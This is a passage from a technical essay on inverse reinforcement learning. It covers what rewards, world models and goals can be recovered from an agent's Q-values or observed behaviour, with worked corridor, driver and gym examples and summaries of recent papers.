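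These rewards belong to the steps the policy takes. The 1 appears beside S2 because the agent earns it on the way out of S2 to the right, and V contains no information about a step left from there. If we took the table to mean that any step out of S2 pays 1, an agent trained on that reward would pace between S1 and S2 forever, for a return of 5.26 from S2, instead of leaving for a return of 1. Q-values fill this gap because they cover every action:

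R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) V(s')

For a step left from S2, this gives 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, and the other two leftward steps also give 0.

With the wrong discount factor of 0.8, the rewards computed from the Q-table are 0.09, 0.1 and 1 for the steps right and 0.081, 0.081 and 0.09 for the steps left. Checking these rewards against the agent's values would not expose the mistake, because together with γ = 0.8 they reproduce the whole Q-table. But they can lead to different behaviour when used with another discount factor. Because every step now has a positive reward, an agent with γ above about 0.905 does best by moving back and forth between S1 and S2 forever. Under the true reward, it would walk to G at any γ between 0 and 1.

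Errors in learned values also distort the recovered rewards. When the corridor agent learns by temporal differences with η = 0.5, its estimates after three walks are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.875. Even with the correct γ, the formula gives rewards of −0.30, −0.34 and 0.875, as if the first two steps towards the exit were penalised. After ten walks, these false penalties have shrunk to about 0.04 and 0.01.

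*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) uses this subtraction in the last stage of its method for learning rewards. The method computes Q(s,a) − γV(s') for each recorded step, clips extreme results, rescales the rest and trains a network to predict them. Clipping keeps the training stable but also shrinks any true reward that exceeds the limit.

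### Why the highest value need not mark the goal

The state with the highest value, which can be found without the subtraction, is not always the agent's destination. In the corridor it is S2, because an agent in G has no reward left to collect. The highest value does mark the destination if the reward continues there. For example, if the run never ends and G gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in it after arriving, the values are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, and G has the highest. But a state the agent cannot reach, such as a sealed room that gives a reward of 2 per step, can also have a high value.

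The formula for R suggests looking for rewards where the value falls, not where it peaks. When γ is close to 1, the reward for a step is roughly the value before it minus the value after it. In the corridor, the value drops from 1 to 0 when the agent collects its reward. A fall can also result from bad luck, so the observer has to average over every possible next state, weighted by its probability. To find the state an agent is heading for, it is safer to follow its policy forward from the start, which again requires the transition probabilities.

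### What Q-values leave open

Redistribution moves reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's expected reward, so it leaves Q-values the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other change to the reward function does this, whether the Q-function belongs to a given policy or to the optimal one. The proof rearranges the Bellman equation to put the expected reward on one side and the Q-values on the other. Each side determines the other, so the Q-values stay the same exactly when the expected rewards do.

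Redistribution stops being harmless when the transition probabilities change. On the slippery floor in S2, where a step right reaches G with probability 0.8, let x be the reward for reaching G and y the reward for slipping. The Q-values tell us only that

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8

Now suppose somebody dries part of the floor, and the probability of reaching G rises to 0.9. The expected reward becomes 0.9x + 0.1y, which the first equation doesn't restrict. For example, we can make it −5 by choosing x = −10.8 and y = 47.2. The same is true of every action whose transition probabilities change, because two different probability distributions always give two independent equations. A reward learned from Q-values in one environment may therefore be completely unconstrained for those actions in another.

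Skalse and Abate show that if the transition probabilities change in even one state, two rewards that fit the original data equally well can be as far apart in the new environment as their distance measure allows.

However, this worst case depends on extreme rewards. If the probability of reaching G rises only to 0.81, an expected reward of −5 requires x = −115.2 and y = 464.8. If we knew that every reward was between 0 and 1, x would have to be at least 0.75, and the expected reward at a probability of 0.81 would be between 0.7975 and 0.81. A believable limit on the size of rewards therefore removes most of the danger from small changes, but we can't get that limit from the Q-values.

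If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible, so the Q-function determines the reward uniquely. Skalse and colleagues add that V under a known policy is enough if the reward depends only on the state. But these assumptions can be false. In the slippery corridor, a reward that depends only on the state and action must be 0.8 for a step right from S2. It stays at 0.8 when the floor is dry, although the true reward is then 1.

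A better assumption for the corridor is that the reward depends only on where the agent arrives. When the agent steps right from S1, it arrives in S2 and earns 0. Slipping also leaves it in S2, so slipping must earn 0 too, and reaching G must earn 1. The Q-values are the same under both assumptions, but the second gives the right answer on a dry floor.

### From values to transition probabilities

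If we know the reward, we can use the same equation to work out where actions lead. When each action has only one possible result, the value of the next state is (Q(s,a) − R(s,a))/γ. For a step left from S1, this is 0.729/0.9 = 0.81, and S0 is the only cell with that value. The corridor's four cells all have different values, so we can work out where every action leads from its Q-table and rewards. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025) describes this method, which fails when states share a value.

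Mazes often have such ties. Suppose a junction J has two neighbouring rooms, A and B, each one step from the exit and from each other. An agent trained to reach the exit gives both rooms a value of 1. Its Q-value for an action in J is the same whether the action leads to A, to B or to either at random.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, resolve these ties with agents trained on several goals. For each goal g, let M(s',g) be the reward for arriving in s' plus γ times the value of s'. The Bellman equation is then

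Q(s,a,g) = Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) M(s',g)

Each goal gives one equation in the unknown probabilities. The equations form a linear system, MP = Q, in which the matrix M has a row for each goal and a column for each state.

Suppose an action in J leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise. Arriving in either room is worth 0.9 for the exit goal, so the action's Q-value is 0.9p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 for every p, and it doesn't reveal p. For the goal of reaching A, arriving in A gives a reward of 1 and arriving in B is worth 0.9, so the Q-value is p + 0.9(1 − p). If the agent's Q-value for this goal is 0.97, then p is 0.7. An error of 0.01 in that Q-value changes the inferred p by 0.1.

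Larger systems need an algorithm. Q-learning adjusts values until they fit the environment. Letcher and colleagues' method, *P-learning*, keeps the values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until it fits them. For a finite set of states, it starts with a guess P₀ for each action and repeats the update

P ← P − αMᵀ(MP − Q)

where α is a small step size and Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. Letcher and colleagues prove that this converges to

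P∞ = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

Here M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which serves as an inverse when M has none. The first term comes from the Q-values, and the second is what remains of the initial guess. With only the exit goal, an initial guess of p = 0.8 stays at 0.8 because it is already consistent with the Q-values. With both goals, M is invertible, so the second term is zero and every initial guess leads to p = 0.7.

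The number of goals needed depends on how random the environment is. If there are finitely many states and each action has one result, a single goal is enough for almost every reward function. The exceptions include many commonly used rewards, such as 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, but adding random noise to the reward breaks the ties between state values. If actions have random results, the number of goals must in general equal the number of states. If each action can lead to at most N states and we know which ones, N − 1 suitable goals are enough. In continuous environments with random results, the theorems require goals that cover a whole region.

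Recovering an environment's transition probabilities can require Q-values for more than one goal. Letcher and colleagues construct environments with four or more states in which no single goal is enough, even with the Q-values for every policy and every discount factor.

They tested P-learning in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms.

| Variant | Effect of a move | Goals the theory asks for | Goals that were enough |
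|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | As intended | 1 | 1 |
| Windy | As intended half the time, otherwise to one side | 4 | 4 |
| Teleporting | As intended, but four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 68 | 20 |

The researchers tested each recovered model by using it to plan for two goals the agent had never trained on. The resulting policies were optimal in the deterministic variant, within about 1% of the best return in the windy one and within about 0.1% in the teleporting one. The deterministic result used a reward with added noise. In the windy variant, they also gave the method the information that the agent could only stay in its cell or move to one of the four neighbouring cells.

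Letcher and colleagues trained Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, to bring its fingertip to four positions, far fewer goals than the theorems for continuous environments require. Its Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model recovered from them had an error of only 0.00012. Policies planned in that model were nearly optimal for reaching a distant point, a particular pair of joint angles and a particular joint velocity, although the training rewards depended only on the fingertip's position.

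One possible explanation is that Q-values can be far off while the differences between neighbouring ones are nearly right. At Reacher's γ of 0.99, an error of 0.01 on every step can build up to an error of 1 in the value. P-learning uses only the relation between one step and the next, so the accumulated error may have little effect on its results.

Across 42 network sizes, agents with higher returns had more accurate models (rank correlation 0.98). However, this result comes from a single task, and a network too small to learn the task would do badly on both measures.

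In another experiment, two agents learned to drive a car up a hill, one with goals about position and the other with goals about velocity. Their recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Agents with different goals can have nearly the same model of the world, so recovering the model wouldn't tell us which goals an agent had. The errors the two models share may also come from something common to both experiments, such as the network that P-learning fits.

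### When both are unknown

P-learning requires knowing the reward, and recovering the reward requires knowing the transition probabilities. An observer who knows only the values can choose any transition probabilities and use the formula for R(s,a) to compute a reward consistent with the values.

For example, suppose an observer has the corridor's Q-table but believes that the action labelled "right" moves the agent left and vice versa. The formula then gives a reward of 0.081 for walking into the end wall at S0, and 0.171 and 0.19 for moving towards that wall from S1 and S2. Under these rewards, the agent's best plan is to walk to the wall and push against it forever, which from S0 is worth 0.081/(1 − 0.9) = 0.81, the same value as in the table. The Q-table is therefore consistent with both an agent heading for the exit and one heading for the opposite end.

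Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, makes a similar point about behaviour. If we know an agent's goal, we can infer its model of the world from its choices, but we can't infer both the goal and the model without further assumptions. An observer who uses the real transition probabilities is assuming that the agent's value function reflects them. This is reasonable where the agent has plenty of experience, but much less so in places it has never visited.

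### Probing a trained critic

Complex games have too many states to list the value of each in a table. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) instead changed one part of an observation at a time and recorded how the predicted value changed. They studied an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls. One part of its network chooses actions, and another, called the critic, estimates values.

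In Crafter, the agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 moments just before the agent collected its first diamond, and made versions of each with and without the diamond and the pickaxe. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% expected from a random ranking. In similar tests, it gave the highest value to the version with both iron and a stone pickaxe in 87.7% of cases, and gave a ripe plant a higher value than an unripe one in 99.3%. In 82.3% of cases, the presence of water raised the value most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health, and the result for food was similar.

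The diamond test shows that the critic combines two facts instead of responding to the diamond alone. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit model of the world, but a critic could learn that this combination comes just before a reward without modelling how the game moves from one state to the next. The tests used moments just before success, so they are weaker evidence about diamonds that are still far away.

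The agent's predicted values were high at the start of a game, fell as it completed achievements, and then stayed near zero. The most useful result for inferring goals came when Naderi and colleagues swapped the agent's inventory (the items it was carrying) between early and late moments of the same game. In 89.1% of 10,000 pairs, both scenes had a lower predicted value with the late inventory than with the early one. A fuller inventory usually means that the agent has already collected more of the available rewards.

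The agent made a wooden pickaxe in every evaluation game, but an observer who took high value as a sign of its goals would conclude that it avoids tools. As with G in the corridor, the value falls because the agent has already got what it was rewarded for. The effect is so strong that when stone is visible, the predicted value is typically lower if the agent has a wooden pickaxe than if it doesn't, even though it needs the pickaxe to collect the stone.

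The values also helped to explain why the agent ended 69% of its games by walking into lava. Dying this way carried no penalty, while staying alive could bring a negative return. For example, losing a point of health now and regaining it ten steps later has a discounted return of −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. The predicted value was negative just before 71.8% of the deaths in lava. To judge how much this explains, we would also need to know how often the value was negative late in the game when the agent stayed away from lava. Retraining provides better evidence, because a new agent trained with a penalty of 2 for dying no longer walked into lava and collected more diamonds.

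A critic learns to predict the reward its trainers chose. If it learns perfectly, inverting its values recovers that reward, which the trainers already have. Its mistakes are more informative, because they show which features it relies on. For example, if a critic came to rely on colour in the maze where every exit door was red, it would give high values near red objects in a new maze.

Even then, the policy might pursue something else. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value acts directly on its values. But in an agent like the one in Crafter, the critic only helps to train the policy, and deleting the critic after training would not change the agent's behaviour.

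## What can be recovered from behaviour alone?

Observers can rarely read an agent's values directly. With people, animals and most software, they see only which actions the agent takes in which situations. To infer a reward from those actions, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs an assumption about how the agent's actions depend on its reward, called a behavioural model. What can be recovered depends largely on that assumption.

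### One problem in three fields

In 1964, the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who watches an optimal controller can recover the costs it minimises. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question to economics, where researchers took it up in the 1970s. Economists had a practical reason to want the reward and not just a summary of behaviour. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so their behaviour under the old policy is a poor guide to their behaviour under the new one.

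Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so economists had no past data on the effects of a lower one. They estimated what Danish drivers want from a car, then simulated how the same drivers would act under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. They used a dynamic discrete choice model, in which people repeatedly choose among a few options and consider the future when they do.

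Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem to machine learning in 2000. They wanted a way to study how animals and people learn, and to give an artificial agent a reward when nobody can write a good one by hand. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. It learned a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

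Ng and Russell assumed that the observed agent acts optimally. This assumption alone barely narrows down the agent's reward, because a reward of 0 on every step makes every policy optimal and so explains any behaviour. Excluding it still leaves infinitely many rewards, including the shaped corridor's, that make "always go right" optimal. Ng and Russell used linear programming to pick the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. That produces a single answer, but the researcher supplied the criterion, and nothing in the behaviour shows that the agent's real reward has the widest margin.

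### What imperfect choices reveal

An agent that always takes the best action reveals which action is best but not by how much. An agent that sometimes takes the second-best action reveals more, if it makes small mistakes more often than large ones. The usual model is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ)

where λ is a positive number that sets how random the choices are. As λ approaches 0, the agent always takes the best action, and as λ grows, it chooses more and more evenly. With λ = 1 and two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, it takes the better one 73% of the time.

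Economists and computer scientists explain this formula differently. In the economists' model, each option has an extra reward that varies from one occasion to the next and that only the agent can see, such as a sudden craving for soup. In the machine-learning model, the agent earns a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how varied they are. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the hidden rewards follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the two models have the same Q-values and choice probabilities. So a record of states and actions can't show whether someone who varies their lunch has changing tastes or enjoys variety.

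The value of a state in this model is V(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ), a smoothed version of the highest Q-value. Taking the logarithm of the choice formula gives

λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Now write f(s,a) for the expected reward of an action, so that Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γE[V(s')], and rearrange:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

An observer who watches for long enough can estimate π by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, and can estimate the transition probabilities in the same way. Only V remains unknown. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can substitute any function v for V and the resulting f will produce exactly the observed policy.

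To check this, choose any v, define f by the formula, and work out the smoothed value that follows:

λ log Σₐ exp([f(s,a) + γE[v(s')]]/λ) = λ log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ) = v(s)

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the Bellman equation for f. Because that equation has only one solution, v is the value function for f, and the choice formula then gives back π. Every possible value function is therefore consistent with the behaviour, each with its own reward. For example, with four states and two actions there are eight unknown rewards but only four free probabilities. The two probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so four unknowns remain, one for each state.

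The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). This reward is higher for actions the agent takes more often in a given state. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward fits any observed behaviour perfectly but generally differs from the true reward.

### The coast road and the motorway

Suppose a driver takes the coast road 73% of the time and the motorway 27% of the time, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Since log(0.73/0.27) is about 1, the Q-values differ by 1:

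(difference in immediate reward) + 0.9 × (difference in the value of the next state) = 1

The table gives three of the infinitely many solutions. The second-to-last column shows how often the driver would take the coast road if both roads led to the same car park. The last column shows how often the driver would take it if it had a toll worth 1 unit of reward.

| Explanation | Extra immediate reward | Extra value of next state | Same car park | Toll of 1 |
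|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drive is pleasant | 1 | 0 | 73% | 50% |
| The parking is better | 0 | 1.11 | 50% | 50% |
| The drive is awful, but the parking is superb | −8 | 10 | 0.03% | 50% |

The explanations lead to completely different predictions about the new car park but the same prediction about the toll, which lowers the same Q-value by 1 under all of them. We can therefore predict the toll's effect without knowing why the driver prefers the coast. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that important classes of predictions are similarly reliable even when the underlying reward is uncertain.

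Watching more drives doesn't help to choose between the rows. It reduces the standard error of the estimated difference of 1 from about 0.23 after 100 drives to about 0.023 after 10,000, but it doesn't show how that difference divides between the road and the parking. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result of this kind for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. Earlier guarantees, which concerned how well the learned reward accounts for the behaviour, improved only in proportion to 1/√n. The new result measures error by its effect on the fit, so it doesn't cover changes to the weights that leave behaviour the same. If no weighted sum of the features describes the agent correctly, the estimate converges to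 the best-fitting one.

### Separating reward now from reward later

A second driver with the same tastes but less patience would show whether the coast road's attraction is the drive or the parking. Let x be the extra immediate reward of the coast road and y the extra value of its parking, and suppose nothing of interest happens after the driver parks. For a driver with γ = 0.9, x + 0.9y = 1. If a driver with γ = 0.5 also takes the coast road 73% of the time, then x + 0.5y = 1, so y = 0 and the attraction is the drive. If the impatient driver takes it only 64% of the time, then x + 0.5y is about 0.56, so y is about 1.11 and the attraction is the parking.

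Cao and colleagues prove a general result for two agents that have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Their policies together determine the reward up to a constant, provided the agents' actions affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways. The policies can't determine the constant because adding the same amount to the reward at every step of an endless task doesn't change either agent's choices.

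The two settings also need to differ enough. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.01 in one of the measured differences changes y by 0.025. With 0.9 and 0.89, it changes y by 1, nearly the whole effect. The assumption that both agents have the same reward is hard to defend for two different people, but easier to accept for one person before and after a road closes.

A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second discount factor. On the last step, the agent has no later choices to prepare for, so if the observer knows what each final state is worth, the agent's choices reveal differences in immediate reward. Its choices on earlier steps then reveal how it values the states that follow. Cao and colleagues show when these choices determine the whole reward up to a constant. The choices are not enough if the environment runs in a fixed cycle. In the earlier example where morning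 and evening alternate, adding 0.9 to every morning reward and subtracting 1 from every evening reward would change no choice at γ = 0.9.

Economists more often assume they know the reward of one action in every state, and they call this known reward an anchor. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor was the cost of a new engine. Substituting the anchor into the formula for f gives an equation for V alone, and V then determines every other reward.

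Take a worker with a standing job offer. Each week, she accepts it with probability 0.73, which ends the run, or waits with probability 0.27. If waiting has a reward of 0, then

V = 0 + 0.9V − log 0.27

so V is about 13.1, and accepting must be worth 13.1 + log 0.73, or about 12.8. If a week of waiting really has a reward of −1, the same steps give a V of 3.1 and a job worth 2.8. Both answers fit her behaviour exactly. But suppose she learns that the offer expires this week and that nothing will replace it. By the first answer, she has a 1 in 350,000 chance of letting it go, and by the second, a 1 in 45 chance.

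Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because a model with an anchor can still represent any pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust call the anchor "far from innocuous". Both can be right. In the worker example, no choice she makes in the original situation could refute the anchor, but predictions about a new situation depend heavily on it.

Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Adversarial IRL, a method from 2018, uses this assumption to learn a reward and a potential as two separate functions. In one test that Rawat and Rust describe, its developers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained by a method that doesn't separate the reward from the potential failed completely, while the separated reward allowed the robot to learn a new way of crawling. Kang shows that the separation is guaranteed to be correct only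 if the reward depends on the state alone, each action has one possible result, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. For the driver, the first condition would rule out by assumption that one road is more pleasant than the other, because both roads start in the same state and would have to give the same immediate reward.

### What each kind of data fixes

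Besides giving demonstrations, people can compare two recorded runs, or parts of runs, and say which is better. Skalse and colleagues worked out what each source of evidence would leave undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data. The table uses the reward changes introduced earlier: potential shaping, scaling, redistribution and the wider class of optimality-preserving changes.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
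|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any optimality-preserving change |
| A noisy agent's choice probabilities in every state | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| The exact return of every full run | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at the start, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of full runs | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and rewards for unreachable steps |
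| Error-free comparisons of full runs | At least the changes in the row above, and positive scaling |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of runs | Positive scaling and rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments more |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones, for the same reason that noisy choices do. Suppose three runs have returns of 3, 2 and 0. A person who never errs reveals only their order. A person whose errors follow the choice formula with λ = 1 prefers the first to the second 73% of the time and the second to the third 88% of the time, so these frequencies also reveal the gaps between the returns. The gaps matter whenever outcomes are uncertain. A guaranteed return of 2 is better than a coin toss between 3 and 0, but if the middle run had a return of 1, the order would be the same and the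 coin toss would be better.

Comparisons between parts of runs leave the least ambiguity about the reward because a part can be as short as one step, and comparing one step with no step at all reveals that step's reward directly. This assumes that people's errors follow the formula exactly and that people judge only what happens in the part they see, though they may be judging what they expect to happen afterwards.

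Real demonstrations contain less information than the first two rows suggest, because demonstrations cover only the states the agent visits. In the corridor with the side door, an optimal agent never uses the door. If we know that entering G gives 1, we can infer from the agent's runs only that leaving through the door, including anything that might lie beyond it, is worth at most 0.81.

Whether these gaps matter depends on what the reward is for. If we want an optimal policy for the same environment, Skalse and colleagues show that almost every source is good enough, though error-free comparisons are the main exception. They also prove that combining two sources reduces the uncertainty if each reveals something the other misses. For example, error-free comparisons of parts of runs don't determine the reward's scale, and a noisy agent's choices don't distinguish rewards that differ by potential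 shaping, but the two together usually resolve both ambiguities.

### Choosing from a list of goals

An observer who already has a short list of possible goals has an easier task. Bayesian goal inference starts with a probability for each candidate goal g, and multiplies it by the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted as this one did:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × π(a₁|s₁,g) × π(a₂|s₂,g) × …

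Suppose somebody stands in the middle of a long corridor with an exit at each end. At each step, they move towards their chosen exit with probability 0.73 and away from it with probability 0.27. If we start with even odds, the probability that they want the right-hand exit rises to 73% after one step to the right, 88% after two and 95% after three. If we had started at 10%, perhaps because the right-hand exit is usually locked, the same three steps would raise the probability to 69%.

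The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested how people infer goals from behaviour. They showed participants simple animations of an agent moving through a maze with several possible destinations, and asked them to rate how likely each destination was to be the agent's goal. The ratings closely matched a Bayesian model in which the agent plans its route roughly rationally, especially when the model allowed the agent to change its goal along the way. These experiments are good evidence about how people judge goals, but they don't show how often such judgements would be right about real agents, whose goals may not be among the possibilities an observer considers.

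The place an agent visits most is not always its goal. Somebody on the way to the attic must pass through the hall, but so must almost everybody else in the house. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, correct for this by taking into account how hard each goal is to reach. In their model, the probability of a goal after a run τ is

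P(g|τ) ∝ P(g) exp(Σ r_g(s,a)) / Z_g

where r_g is the reward for pursuing g. Z_g measures how much of that reward an agent would tend to collect over all possible runs, so it is larger for goals that are easy to reach by accident.

Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, and a random walk through the house passes through the hall 80% of the time and reaches the attic 1% of the time. Averaging exp(reward) over random walks gives a Z of about 2.37 for the hall and 1.02 for the attic. If we then see someone pass through the hall and reach the attic, the formula without Z gives each goal a probability of 50%. Dividing by Z raises the attic's probability to 70%. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an existing method without this correction can mistake one agent's reward for another's.

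Their own method requires no human demonstrations or rewards for training. An agent repeatedly picks a state it has rarely visited and practises reaching it. The goal of each attempt is known, so the attempts can be used to train a network that infers goals from behaviour. After training, the agent is shown a single demonstration, infers its goal and pursues it. The method imitated experts better than earlier methods in several simulated control tasks. It also did well with experts trained to run, jump or flip, once the list of goals included the body's speed as well as its position. In the tests on reaching goals, however, the experts had learned by much the same algorithm as the imitator, so the behavioural model was close to correct, which it would not be for people.

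### Beliefs as well as preferences

People act on what they believe their actions will do, and those beliefs can be wrong. If the driver hasn't heard that the car park by the coast road has closed, an observer who knows about the closure may conclude that the driver enjoys the scenery.

If beliefs about transitions are also unknown, an observer of a problem with four states and two actions must infer eight rewards, 24 free transition probabilities and a discount factor from the same four choice probabilities. If the driver cares only about finding a parking space, the observed difference of 1 equals 0.9 times the value of a space times the extra chance of finding one by the coast road. The choices are consistent with both a space worth 2.22 and an extra chance of 50 percentage points, and a space worth 4.44 and an extra chance of 25 points.

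Most economists deal with this by assuming rational expectations, that is, that people's beliefs match the actual frequencies. The observer can then measure the transition probabilities and solve for the reward. Rawat and Rust also describe the reverse approach, assuming the reward and inferring the beliefs, which works when the reward is obvious. In a study of professional tennis, researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further assumptions about the form of the beliefs, they could infer how players think the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. This approach could also reveal mistaken beliefs, which the assumption of rational expectations rules out.

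### When the behavioural model is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that this will never be quite true for people, since fully explaining how people turn rewards into actions would mean answering many of the main questions of psychology. They therefore ask how wrong a model of the agent can be before it leads to false conclusions, and give necessary and sufficient conditions for each of the standard models.

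The formula for f shows that some errors matter far more than others. Suppose an observer thinks λ is 2 when it is 1. Doubling λ and v in the formula doubles every reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For the worker, accepting the job would appear to be worth 25.6 instead of 12.8, and waiting would still be worth 0.

An error in the discount factor does more harm. An observer who thinks the worker's γ is 0.8, when it is really 0.9, gets a V of 6.5 and a job worth 6.2, because the observer mistakes the worker's patience for a lower opinion of the job. An agent with this reward and the correct γ accepts the offer only about half the time instead of 73%.

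People may not have a fixed discount factor at all. Many experiments suggest that they discount hyperbolically, so that a reward after t steps has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. This can make them change their minds as time passes. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of somebody deciding whether to join a gym. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth

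−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so joining and exercising looks better than going home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better.

What the person does depends on how they handle this conflict. A *resolute* person sticks to the first plan, and joins and exercises. A *naïve* person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees this and never joins. All three have the same reward and discounting but behave differently. An observer who assumes ordinary discounting and optimal choices can explain the naïve person's behaviour only by inferring that they like buying memberships. If going home earns 0, the observer must conclude that buying a membership earns at least 0, although its true reward is −1.

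Knowing the exact form of the discounting doesn't solve the whole problem. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly all environments where every run ends within a fixed number of steps, the behaviour of such a person is consistent with rewards that have different best policies under ordinary discounting with factor γ, unless the person's discount for the first step happens to equal γ. As the impatient driver illustrates, we can't tell from the behaviour of somebody with one attitude to delay what somebody with the same tastes and a different attitude would do. An adviser therefore couldn't work out from the gym member's visits alone what a more consistent version of that member would choose.

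### Can the model be learned too?

If no simple model is right, we might hope to learn the person's way of deciding from the same behaviour as their reward, and prefer the simplest combination that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 why this fails. Consider again the naïve person who joins the gym and goes home. Here are four combinations that fit:

- The person is perfectly rational, and their reward is for joining and going home.
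- The person always chooses the worst action, and has a penalty for joining and going home.
- The person has no goals and simply follows a routine.
- The person wants to be fit but puts too much weight on immediate discomfort.

Describing the first three combinations takes hardly more words than describing the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that combinations like these are always almost as simple as the simplest possible. The fourth, the true one, must also include the person's bias, so its description will probably be longer. A preference for simplicity therefore gives us no reason to choose it, and may count against it.

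Watching the person in more environments doesn't remove the difficulty, because a reward for doing whatever they do can also fit their behaviour in every new environment. Two environments were enough in Cao and colleagues' theorem because it assumes a particular model of behaviour in advance.

The argument shows that behaviour and simplicity are not enough to infer people's goals, though it might still be possible with other knowledge. Most people would pick the fourth explanation at once, because they know that exercise is unpleasant and that people value their health but often give in to temptation. The replies to Armstrong and Mindermann are attempts to supply this kind of knowledge.

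One approach is to build known human biases into the model. Researchers have made versions of IRL for people who discount hyperbolically and for risk-averse people. In experiments with a range of biases from psychology, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. A model that is only roughly right may therefore still be useful, although the results cover only the biases they tested.

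Another approach is to learn the model and the reward from different data. An observer might watch somebody play a game with known scoring to learn what mistakes they make, then use that to interpret their choices where the reward is unknown. Shah and colleagues tried learning the two in separate steps in 2019 and, as Skalse and Abate report, ran into significant practical difficulties. The approach also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings, but somebody who plans well in a game may plan badly elsewhere, for example by paying for a gym they never use.

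## What goes wrong when value is mistaken for reward?

A *terminal goal* is wanted for its own sake, while an *instrumental goal* is wanted because it leads to something else. The drive along the coast road is a terminal goal for a driver who enjoys it, but an instrumental goal for one who only wants the parking. In an MDP, a terminal goal is a state with a high reward, and an instrumental goal is a state with a high value but little or no reward of its own. In the corridor, G is the terminal goal because entering it earns the reward. S2 is an instrumental goal because entering it earns no reward but puts the agent one step from the exit.

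*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with chess. For a player who only wants to win, the reward is 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for any other. Keeping the queen has value because it usually helps the player win, but it earns no reward, so the player should give up the queen if that wins the game.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI assistant that sees its user, Alice, choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second. If it mistakes vegetables, her means to health, for an end in themselves, it will keep serving her food she dislikes even when something else would keep her just as healthy.

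### A three-state example

Mistaking value for reward can do harm far out of proportion to the size of the mistake. Marklund and colleagues show this with an MDP whose common, instrumental and terminal states give rewards of 0, −1 and M per step. It resembles a workshop that waits a long time for each order, works on it at a small cost, and collects a large payment on delivery.

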